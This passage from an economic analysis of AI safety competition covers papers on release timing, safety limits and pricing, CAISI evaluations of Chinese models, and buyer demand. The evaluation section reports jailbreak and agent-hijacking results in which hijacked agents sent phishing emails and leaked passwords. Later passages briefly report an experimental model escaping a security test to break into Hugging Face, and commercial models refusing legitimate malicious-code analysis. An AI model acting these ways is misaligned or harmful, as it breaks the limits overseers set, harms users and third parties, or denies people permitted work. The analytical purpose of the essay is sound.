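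Firms can also wait too long. When one firm releases its system, its rival learns about its own system without having to release it. Each firm may therefore hold back and let the other experiment, even when their combined profit would be highest if both released at once. In the general version of the model, firms release too early when the risk is low and too little when it is somewhat higher. If the risk is higher still, no firm releases in the first period, which is the right outcome.

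The firm that waits is safer. Suppose testing catches only half of unsafe systems. A clean test lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 11%. If the rival has already released a system that proved safe, the chance falls further, to about 5%. If the rival's system failed, the chance rises to 43% despite the clean test, and the second firm would probably stay out. So a firm that enters after a successful launch is about a quarter as likely to have an unsafe system as the firm that went first.

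Waiting helps a rival only if problems come to light quickly. If criminals take a year to find a dangerous use for a model, a rival that waited three months will have learned little. Choi and colleagues also leave out price competition and differences between products, so their second firm has no reason to make its system worse.

### A newcomer with a looser safety limit

A small company may escape harm from actions that would damage a large one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how much this helps a newcomer. In the paper, two companies each label some of their training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one, then train a model on the mixture. The model is a linear regression, a simple statistical method whose errors shrink with more data much as a language model's do.

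Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that each company wants the best performance it can get without exceeding a limit on safety violations, beyond which its reputation suffers. They give the newcomer a looser limit because some regulation is stricter for companies that use a lot of computing power in training, and because the public has fewer chances to discover the faults of a model with few users. They also assume that all users choose whichever model performs best.

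The incumbent's safety work puts a ceiling on its performance. Even with unlimited data, some of its examples pull the model away from the most useful answer. A newcomer with no safety limit can therefore match it with a finite amount of data, in proportion to

(incumbent's share of safety examples)^(−2/ν)

where ν measures how fast errors fall as data grows. Jagadeesan and colleagues use 0.34, an estimate for language models. With that value, if the incumbent has to raise its share of safety examples from 10% to 20%, the newcomer needs only about a sixtieth as much data as before.

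Their main scaling result covers an incumbent with limited data. The amount of data a newcomer needs grows in proportion to the incumbent's data raised to a power, which falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as the incumbent gets bigger. At first, the newcomer needs about as much data as the incumbent. In the middle range, which is fairly narrow, multiplying the incumbent's data by 16 multiplies the newcomer's requirement by only 8. Eventually, adding to the incumbent's data doesn't change how much the newcomer needs.

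A newcomer with its own safety limit can still enter if that limit is looser than the incumbent's, but it loses much of its advantage as the two limits converge. Each time its performance advantage halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data at first, and later 15 times or more.

The newcomer ends up less safe by choice, but both firms go right up to their limits, and the gap between them comes entirely from the assumption that those limits differ. Users care only about performance, so the newcomer cuts safety to make its product better in their eyes, which is not a low-quality position.

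Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies could encourage competition but also lead to "a race to the bottom for safety". They leave open whether the newcomer survives in the long run. If it succeeds, it will presumably attract the same scrutiny as the incumbent. CAISI promptly tested GLM-5.2, which suggests that a well-known newcomer may attract attention even at the start.

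### Businesses that pay for a model's mistakes

Safeguards are easier to sell to a customer that loses money when the model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one AI company supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

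The AI company first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. More training means fewer accidents, and Tsoy assumes it does not make the model less useful.

Suppose five businesses sell products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the businesses do at least some of the training themselves, their models end up with 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins sales from its rivals, but much of that gain cancels out when all of them reduce accidents.

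More competitors do not necessarily mean more safety, however. With two businesses instead of five, each would use about 21% more safety data, because each would sell more and so have more to lose from accidents. The amount used with five businesses is about 3% below what would be best for businesses and their customers together, even before counting direct harm to customers from accidents.

The AI company may collect too little safety data because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as each business, and if the value of its data grows with the square root of the amount, it collects about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The businesses make up the difference with their own data, so their models are no less safe, but five businesses are paying for work that the AI company could have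 done for all of them.

This model has no trailing firm, because the businesses are identical and the main version has only one AI company. In an extension with several AI companies, Tsoy finds that competition lowers their fees without changing how much safety training they do. Businesses that use an open-weight model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because the company that supplies the model would do no further safety work for them.

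Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. The result is a reason to expect decent safeguards where lacking them hurts the buyer. But a travel agency that uses a model would not be hurt if a stranger used the same model to help make a weapon.

### When a slightly better model takes the whole low end

In *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, He, Yang and Zhao (2026) return to the classical order, in which firms choose quality first and price second, but in their model the low-quality position is not viable. Their buyers are workers with different levels of skill. A worker who uses an AI can solve any problem that either the worker or the AI could solve alone.

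Suppose solving all of a month's problems is worth $1,000. The leader's model can solve the easiest 70% and the laggard's the easiest 60%.

| Share the worker can solve alone | Gain from the leader's model | Gain from the laggard's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600 | $500 | $100 |
| 30% | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| 55% | $150 | $50 | $100 |
| 65% | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Every worker who can solve less than 60% alone would pay exactly $100 more for the leader's model than for the laggard's. If the laggard gives its model away, the leader can charge $99 and still sell to all of them. Unlike Shaked and Sutton's buyers, these workers all value the difference between the two products equally, even though they gain very different amounts from AI.

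A trailing developer would not gain by lowering its model's quality, because the leader could then charge more and still keep every customer. It can make money only by overtaking the leader, and a small lead is enough. He et al. show that a tie in model quality is unstable whenever a small lead would bring in more revenue than it costs to develop.

The economic model also predicts that a developer gains nothing by selling a cheaper, weaker AI model alongside its best one. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, so the economic model must be missing something important. It is probably missing differences in running costs, since it assumes that every AI model costs the same to serve. If the leader's model cost $120 a month more to run than the laggard's, the laggard could charge just under $20 and win nearly all the less skilled workers instead of the leader.

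He and colleagues model only capability. If safeguards also stop a model from solving some useful problems, their result implies that even a small loss of capability could drive away many customers. Suppose two developers have equal running costs, and the leader's model solves 70% of problems without safeguards but 68% with them. An unrestricted rival that solves 69% would then win every customer who could use either model. The rival would be less safe because it wanted to offer the best product.

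### Firms that make different mistakes

Both firms can keep their customers if buyers care about different errors. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) distinguishes false positives from false negatives. For example, an AI hiring tool can recommend an unsuitable candidate or reject a good one. A small laboratory may worry more about the first mistake, and a large technology company more about the second. A safety filter can also make both kinds of error, by blocking a harmless request or missing a dangerous one.

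Suppose two firms sell filters to 1,000 customers. The filters sometimes block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones, and the more customers mind one kind of error, the less they mind the other. A customer who cares about only one kind would pay $100 to avoid ten extra percentage points of it. Firm A blocks 20% of harmless requests and misses 20% of dangerous ones. Firm B blocks 10% and misses 30%. Each charges $100 and sells to half the customers. Firm A can then reduce one of its error rates by five percentage points.

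| Firm A's choice | Firm A's price | Firm A's customers | Firm A's revenue | Firm B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 | 500 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Misses 15% instead of 20% | $133 | 533 | $71,100 | $54,400 |
| Blocks 15% instead of 20% | $83 | 556 | $46,300 | $29,600 |

Firm A gains by improving where it is already better. Fixing its weakness would win more customers, but it would also make the two filters more alike and push prices down, and the firm would lose more from lower prices than it gained from extra sales. Kumar proves that this holds for both firms whenever each is better at one kind of error. When a firm improves where it is already better, customers are worse off overall because both firms raise their prices.

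Kumar's further conclusion that a firm worse on both kinds of error leaves the market seems too strong. By the same reasoning as Nilssen's condition, such a firm can still sell if its disadvantage in one kind of error is more than twice its disadvantage in the other. With gaps of 30 and 10 percentage points, it could charge about $33 and sell to a sixth of the customers. It would earn more if the larger gap grew, much as a trailing firm in the classical models gains from staying well behind.

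For AI safeguards, Kumar's result suggests one strict developer and one permissive developer, each becoming more so. But the result requires customers who lose money both when a model misses something harmful and when it blocks something harmless. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud fits this description well. A customer whose model would help someone else commit a crime probably notices only the harmless requests that the model blocks.

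### What the models assume about safety

The models give different answers partly because they make different assumptions about who suffers when a system is unsafe. In Tsoy's model, buyers suffer, so they pay for safety. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, only a developer under scrutiny suffers. In the race models, everyone suffers, but a developer that slows down bears the whole loss from doing so while sharing the benefit with everyone else.

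| Model | What the firms choose | Main assumption | Result | Is the laggard less safe by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Being first is worth a great deal, and a disaster hurts every firm | More firms mean more speed and more risk | Yes in the invented example, in order to catch up |
| Choi and colleagues | When to release | The first firm keeps a larger share | Firms may release too early or wait too long | No, waiting makes it safer |
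| Jagadeesan and colleagues | How much training data to devote to safety | The newcomer has a looser limit, and users want only performance | The newcomer can enter with less data | Yes, up to its limit |
| Tsoy | How much safety training to do | Businesses pay for accidents | Businesses do more than is best for industry profit, and the AI company may do less | There is no laggard |
| He and colleagues | Capability, then price | Less skilled users all value an improvement equally | A slightly better model takes the low end | Safety is not in the model, and lower quality earns nothing |
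| Kumar | Which kind of error to reduce | Buyers mind different errors | Each firm improves where it already leads | Possibly on one kind of error, but not on both |

Only the models by Kumar and by He and colleagues let firms compete on price, and neither includes harm to outsiders. The models that include such harm leave out prices. A model of the trailing developer's choice would need both price competition and harm to outsiders, as well as buyers who may be unable to check a developer's safeguards and regulators who may set a minimum.

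## Cheaper AI models, their safeguards and their buyers

Prices and tests can show whether a trailing developer's model is cheaper and less safeguarded than the leader's. But we have to use the developer's finances, its methods and the rules it works under to infer whether it chose lower quality or could do no better. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese developers, because US government testers have concentrated on them.

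### Five government evaluations

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Only two of the evaluations measured safeguards in any detail.

| Published | Model | What the evaluation covered | Did it test safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, censorship | Yes |
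| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Capability, censorship, downloads | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Capability, security, safeguards | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Hacking ability | Only in passing |

For the first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common attack on safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

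The 94% figure applies only to the model under attack. A model that fails against a well-known attack may still refuse harmful requests made without one.

GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public attacks, which often made its answers less detailed. However, it refused none of the exploit-development tasks, and it was also weak on biology. The questions differed from those of 2025, so the results are not directly comparable.

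The GLM-5.2 tests may exaggerate the gap with US models. CAISI tested the US models with the filters that their developers provide to the public, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a company that downloaded the model might. It did not test the service that Z.ai sells, which might be stricter.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, measured how well Kimi K3 could attack computers. On a simulated company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but the testers had switched off the US models' filters, so the assessment doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards. It does show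 a trailing model becoming more dangerous while its safeguards still allow this kind of work.

An August 2026 article in Just Security called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and cited CAISI's five reports. The reports don't fully support that claim, because two of them did not test safeguards and the GLM-5.2 results were mixed.

CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in its findings. When it published the DeepSeek results, it quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April and had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda. These circumstances may affect which measurements the public sees, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

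### Whether the trailing models are cheaper

In 2025, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI had chosen a smaller US model to match V3.1's abilities, and that CAISI acknowledged the limits of the comparison. Still, a firm in the low-quality position offers lower quality at a lower price, and DeepSeek's model had weaker safeguards at a higher cost. Buyers who knew about both would have had little reason to choose it, unless they wanted weights they could download or alter.

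By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had looked for US models that neither performed much worse nor cost much more per token, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of text sent to it and $3.48 per million that it wrote. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, V4 Pro would be cheaper only on tasks where it wrote about as much as it read, or more. (Both developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.)

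The price advantage could disappear quickly. After OpenAI cut prices in July, text from GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a third as much as text from V4 Pro had cost in CAISI's comparison.

Chinese models are much cheaper than the leaders' better ones. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports estimates from the bank UBS that Chinese developers often charge 10% to 20% of foreign prices and keep gross margins of 20% to 40%. If that is right, their prices more than cover the cost of serving their customers. Li attributes the low costs to cheaper electricity and data centres, chips that sit idle less, and smaller models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each task.

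Weak safeguards can explain very little of this price difference. Suppose a foreign developer charges $100 for some amount of work and a Chinese one charges $15, of which $10.50 is spent on computing. Filters as efficient as Anthropic's 2026 version would add about 10 cents to the computing cost, and the 2025 version would add about $2.50, so the Chinese developer could use either and still charge far less. Safety training and testing would cost more, but developers pay for those once per model.

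Measures differ on how far behind these developers are. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of V4 Pro of solving a given task. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro came close to US models only two months old. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month gap, as US export controls limit chip supplies and US developers try to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. But Willison reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 55 on an Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

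In the earlier example with capability and safety, a developer close behind the leader had more reason to drop its safeguards than one far behind. Kimi K3.1 looks close behind on that index, and V4 Pro looks far behind in CAISI's tests, but neither the index nor the tests measure how close the products seem to buyers.

### Nine releases out of 857

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a study by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

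| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All those reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Published result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

Antipov (2026) writes in the summary of *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian article on the same study, that only nine releases had a public risk assessment before launch. SemiAnalysis's count was narrower and included published test results on harmful answers, resistance to attacks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities only if it could match them to a particular version of a model.

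Few of the nine documents amounted to a full risk assessment. Only four covered how the model behaves, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities. For another 16 releases, results appeared after launch, a median of 42 days later and at most 349 days later.

The count can also make the companies look more careless than they are. Both articles point out that the companies may have tested models privately. The 857 releases also average about one every three weeks for each company, so many were probably minor versions of a model already on sale. But minor versions can't explain the whole result, because 93% of the releases of reasoning models, the fastest-developing kind, also had no published results.

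Neither article gives a matching count for US developers, and reporting is limited elsewhere too. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents. For 25 of them, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework or compliance standard. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models. It found that reporting on social impacts was sparse, often superficial, and had declined over time in areas such as bias.

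If customers paid more for strong safeguards, a developer with good results would want to publish them before launch. Z.ai had good results to show on agent hijacking, at least compared with other open-weight models, but published none for GLM-5.2. Perhaps it had not run such tests, or didn't think the results would help sell the model.

### Why the safeguards are weaker

Lack of money is the simplest explanation for weaker safeguards, and it may explain the DeepSeek models of 2025, but it will be a poor explanation for the next ones. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which would not pay for anything like the safety work of a leading US developer. But according to CAISI, investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026, up from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek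 was raising at least $12 billion in October.

Lack of skill is also a doubtful explanation, because these companies can control their models' answers when they have to. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Some of that difference may come from the model's Chinese training data. But if much of it is deliberate, Moonshot knew how to shape its model's answers and put its effort into what the authorities cared about.

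Chinese rules give developers little reason to do the same for dangerous capabilities. According to Antipov, the rules mostly cover applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and none requires developers of advanced models to test for dangerous capabilities. A national framework published in September 2026 mentions models that deceive their testers or escape from a closed environment, but it sets no binding limits for the most powerful models. The government also wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. These incentives may change. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun building a safety benchmark, with data leaks and false answers among their concerns.

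US developers also set much of their own safety policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group and that Anthropic restore its earlier commitments to pause. National rules cannot explain why Z.ai's model resisted attacks better than other Chinese models, since the same rules apply to all of them.

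Open weights explain part of the gap, since developers can't enforce filters on copies that other people run. Stanford HAI describes how Chinese developers hurried to catch up after ChatGPT appeared, and how many built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They had reasons for releasing open weights other than to avoid paying for safeguards, and the missing filters were a side effect. But a developer can still train an open-weight model to refuse requests, as Z.ai did for openly malicious hacking requests.

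Release speed may matter most. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that US developers take months to release a finished model, partly because of testing, while Chinese developers spend that time improving theirs. It says this is probably the largest single reason Chinese models stay near the frontier. If a US developer tests a finished model for three months and a Chinese developer releases its own at once, a Chinese model that is 11 months behind will look only eight months behind to customers.

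A developer that skips testing to release sooner is trying to get as close to the leader as it can, like the laggard in a race. That is nearly the opposite of taking a low-quality position, where a firm deliberately keeps its quality below the leader's.

The GLM-5.2 results are also consistent with a developer trying to please its customers. Honest customers may want both the model's resistance to hijacking and its help with exploit development, and they lose almost nothing when it refuses people who announce a criminal purpose. I think this is weak evidence, since it comes from one model and Z.ai may not have planned the pattern. But it looks more like Z.ai was trying to raise quality as buyers judge it than deliberately keeping quality low.

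The evaluations provide no evidence that a developer weakened its safeguards to avoid competing with the leader on price, but they don't rule it out. Internal plans would settle the question, but none have become public.

### Grok's restrictions and its price

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, helps to separate these explanations. It is American and well funded, and its main models are closed, so neither Chinese rules nor open weights nor poverty can explain how it treats safeguards. It has also advertised having fewer restrictions. When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject.

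Grok was no cheaper than its rivals in the summer of 2025, though it should have been if fewer restrictions went with a lower-quality product. xAI launched Grok 4 that July at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed in August at $1.25 and $10. Ordinary subscribers paid $30 a month for Grok and $20 for ChatGPT.

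xAI thus seems to have treated its looser limits as something customers would like, or at least as no reason for a discount. In the terms of the economic models, that makes strictness a matter of taste. In September 2025 xAI also began selling a much cheaper model, Grok 4 Fast, at $0.20 and $0.50. The gap between xAI's own two models was therefore far wider than the gap between Grok 4 and its rivals, and speed and running costs explain it better than restrictions do.

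The comparison shows that a developer can relax its restrictions without becoming the cheap option, but it covers only one company's prices in one year, and prices have changed a lot since. Grok also had other attractions, such as access to posts on the social network X. Interconnects suggests that xAI, which it calls SpaceXAI, probably spends little time testing models before release, much closer to the Chinese developers than to OpenAI and Anthropic. This again suggests that the motive is speed.

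### What buyers choose

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They say companies adopt these models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

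The chairmen are critics of Chinese AI. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China press release that announced the findings, says China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. If companies had said they wanted fewer restrictions, the chairmen would have had a strong incentive to mention it, but weak safeguards are not among the three reasons the report's summary gives for why companies adopt these models. Most buyers seem to choose the models for their price and the freedom to adapt them, and to accept whatever safeguards come with them.

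Some buyers want fewer restrictions. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial US models, but used a Chinese open-weight model after they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The stricter models were worse for Hugging Face on this job, and no discount would have made up for that.

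Hall also cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between hundreds of models. In August, seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. This probably overstates their share of the whole market, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Ranking models by the amount of text they process also favours cheap ones, since people give them the long, repetitive jobs.

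Economists who study demand for language models now use OpenRouter's records as a main source. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin found that new models gain users quickly, but that this growth levels off within weeks. Some took most of their users from rivals, while others mainly brought in new demand. Many applications used several models at once. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that no single model led in every kind of task, and that older and less capable models kept some of their users. They estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, which means a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%.

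These findings support the economic models' assumptions that buyers differ in how much capability they will pay for, and that a cheap AI model may bring in new use as well as take it from a better one. Li also describes companies splitting their work between expensive models for complex tasks and cheap ones for high-volume routine tasks. But when one customer uses both, θ describes each task rather than the customer. For example, a bank may pay for the best model to write its software and use the cheapest one to sort its mail.

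Being the best of the trailing models is not enough to attract users. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. By CAISI's count, after a month it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

### What buyers would pay for safeguards

None of these demand studies measures safeguards, and no published survey or experiment seems to have measured what buyers of AI models would pay for stronger ones. This is a serious gap because almost all of the classical models' predictions about safety depend on that amount and on how much it varies between buyers.

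A method for measuring what buyers would pay already exists. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI assistants, participants talked to four assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing the service bought a subscription at that cost, and the others did not get one.

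Under these rules, a buyer does best by bidding exactly what the subscription is worth to her. Suppose an AI assistant is worth £5 a week to someone. If she bids £3 and the price turns out to be £4, she misses a subscription worth £1 more to her than its price. If she bids £8 and the price turns out to be £7, she has to pay £2 more than the subscription is worth to her.

The same rules would work for two versions of one assistant that differed only in their safeguards. If a buyer bid £6 for the version with strong safeguards and £5 for the other, the stronger safeguards would be worth £1 to that buyer. A low-quality position on safety could be profitable only if the differences between buyers' two bids were mostly positive and varied widely from buyer to buyer.

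The results would depend on who took part. An individual who asks for recipes has little to lose from a hijacked agent, but a company that lets a model handle its customers' data could lose a lot. The researchers would have to tell participants what the safeguards do, which real buyers often don't know, so the bids would show what informed buyers would pay. Actual demand is probably weaker. The researchers would also need to treat protection against hijacking separately from refusals to help with weapons.

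### Losing part of the market

Some customers may not be allowed to buy from a developer with weak safeguards. The House chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, reports that the Trump administration is considering disclosure rules for US companies that use Chinese models. Cautious customers could use the disclosures to decide which suppliers to avoid, though the rules would not themselves exclude any supplier.

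Such exclusion may hurt the laggard less than it seems. In the invented market described earlier, the leader has quality 7 and the laggard has quality 4. Suppose some of the 2,400 buyers, spread evenly over all values of θ, are barred from buying from the laggard, and the leader must charge everyone the same price.

| Buyers closed to the laggard | Leader's price | Laggard's price | Laggard's customers | Laggard's profit | Leader's profit |
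|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42 | $12 | 700 | $8,400 | $58,800 |
| A quarter | $48 | $13.71 | 600 | $8,230 | $65,800 |
| Half | $56 | $16 | 467 | $7,470 | $74,700 |

Losing access to a quarter of the buyers reduces the laggard's profit by only 2%, and buyers bear most of the cost. The leader no longer has to compete for those buyers, so it raises its price, and the laggard can then charge its remaining customers more.

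The laggard loses much more if the leader can charge the protected buyers a separate price, as it might in a government contract. The leader would then keep its price at $42 for everyone else. The laggard would sell to 525 people at $12 and earn $6,300, a quarter less than before. But if only the buyers with the highest θ exclude the laggard, it would lose no customers, because those buyers were already choosing the leader.

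If the laggard could win back the excluded quarter by passing a safety test, with its quality otherwise unchanged, passing would be worth $170 to it in the first case and $2,100 in the second. A government that wanted to use its purchasing power to improve safeguards would therefore do better to negotiate its own price than to let the leader raise prices for everyone.

The House proposal would not have this effect on safeguards anyway, because it excludes models by country. It would shut out a Chinese developer whose safeguards matched the best in the US while still allowing a careless US developer. The approach in Just Security's article, which combines testing Chinese models with restricting them, has the same weakness if a good test result doesn't lift the restriction.

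Exclusion is also hard to enforce for open-weight models. The House report finds that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track. People who run a downloaded model themselves pay its developer nothing, so the developer loses no revenue if a ban stops them. A ban would cost developers more revenue as they begin to charge for their models, which the House report says Chinese developers are now doing.

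The report compares the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that their products endangered US networks, but the warning did little to deter small and rural carriers, which kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay for its removal.

Governments sometimes exclude a product because of its safeguards rather than its origin. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. X first limited image generation on its site to paying subscribers, then within days stopped Grok from making sexualised edits to pictures of real people. Here a developer tightened its restrictions under threat of losing customers, but it also faced investigations in several other countries.
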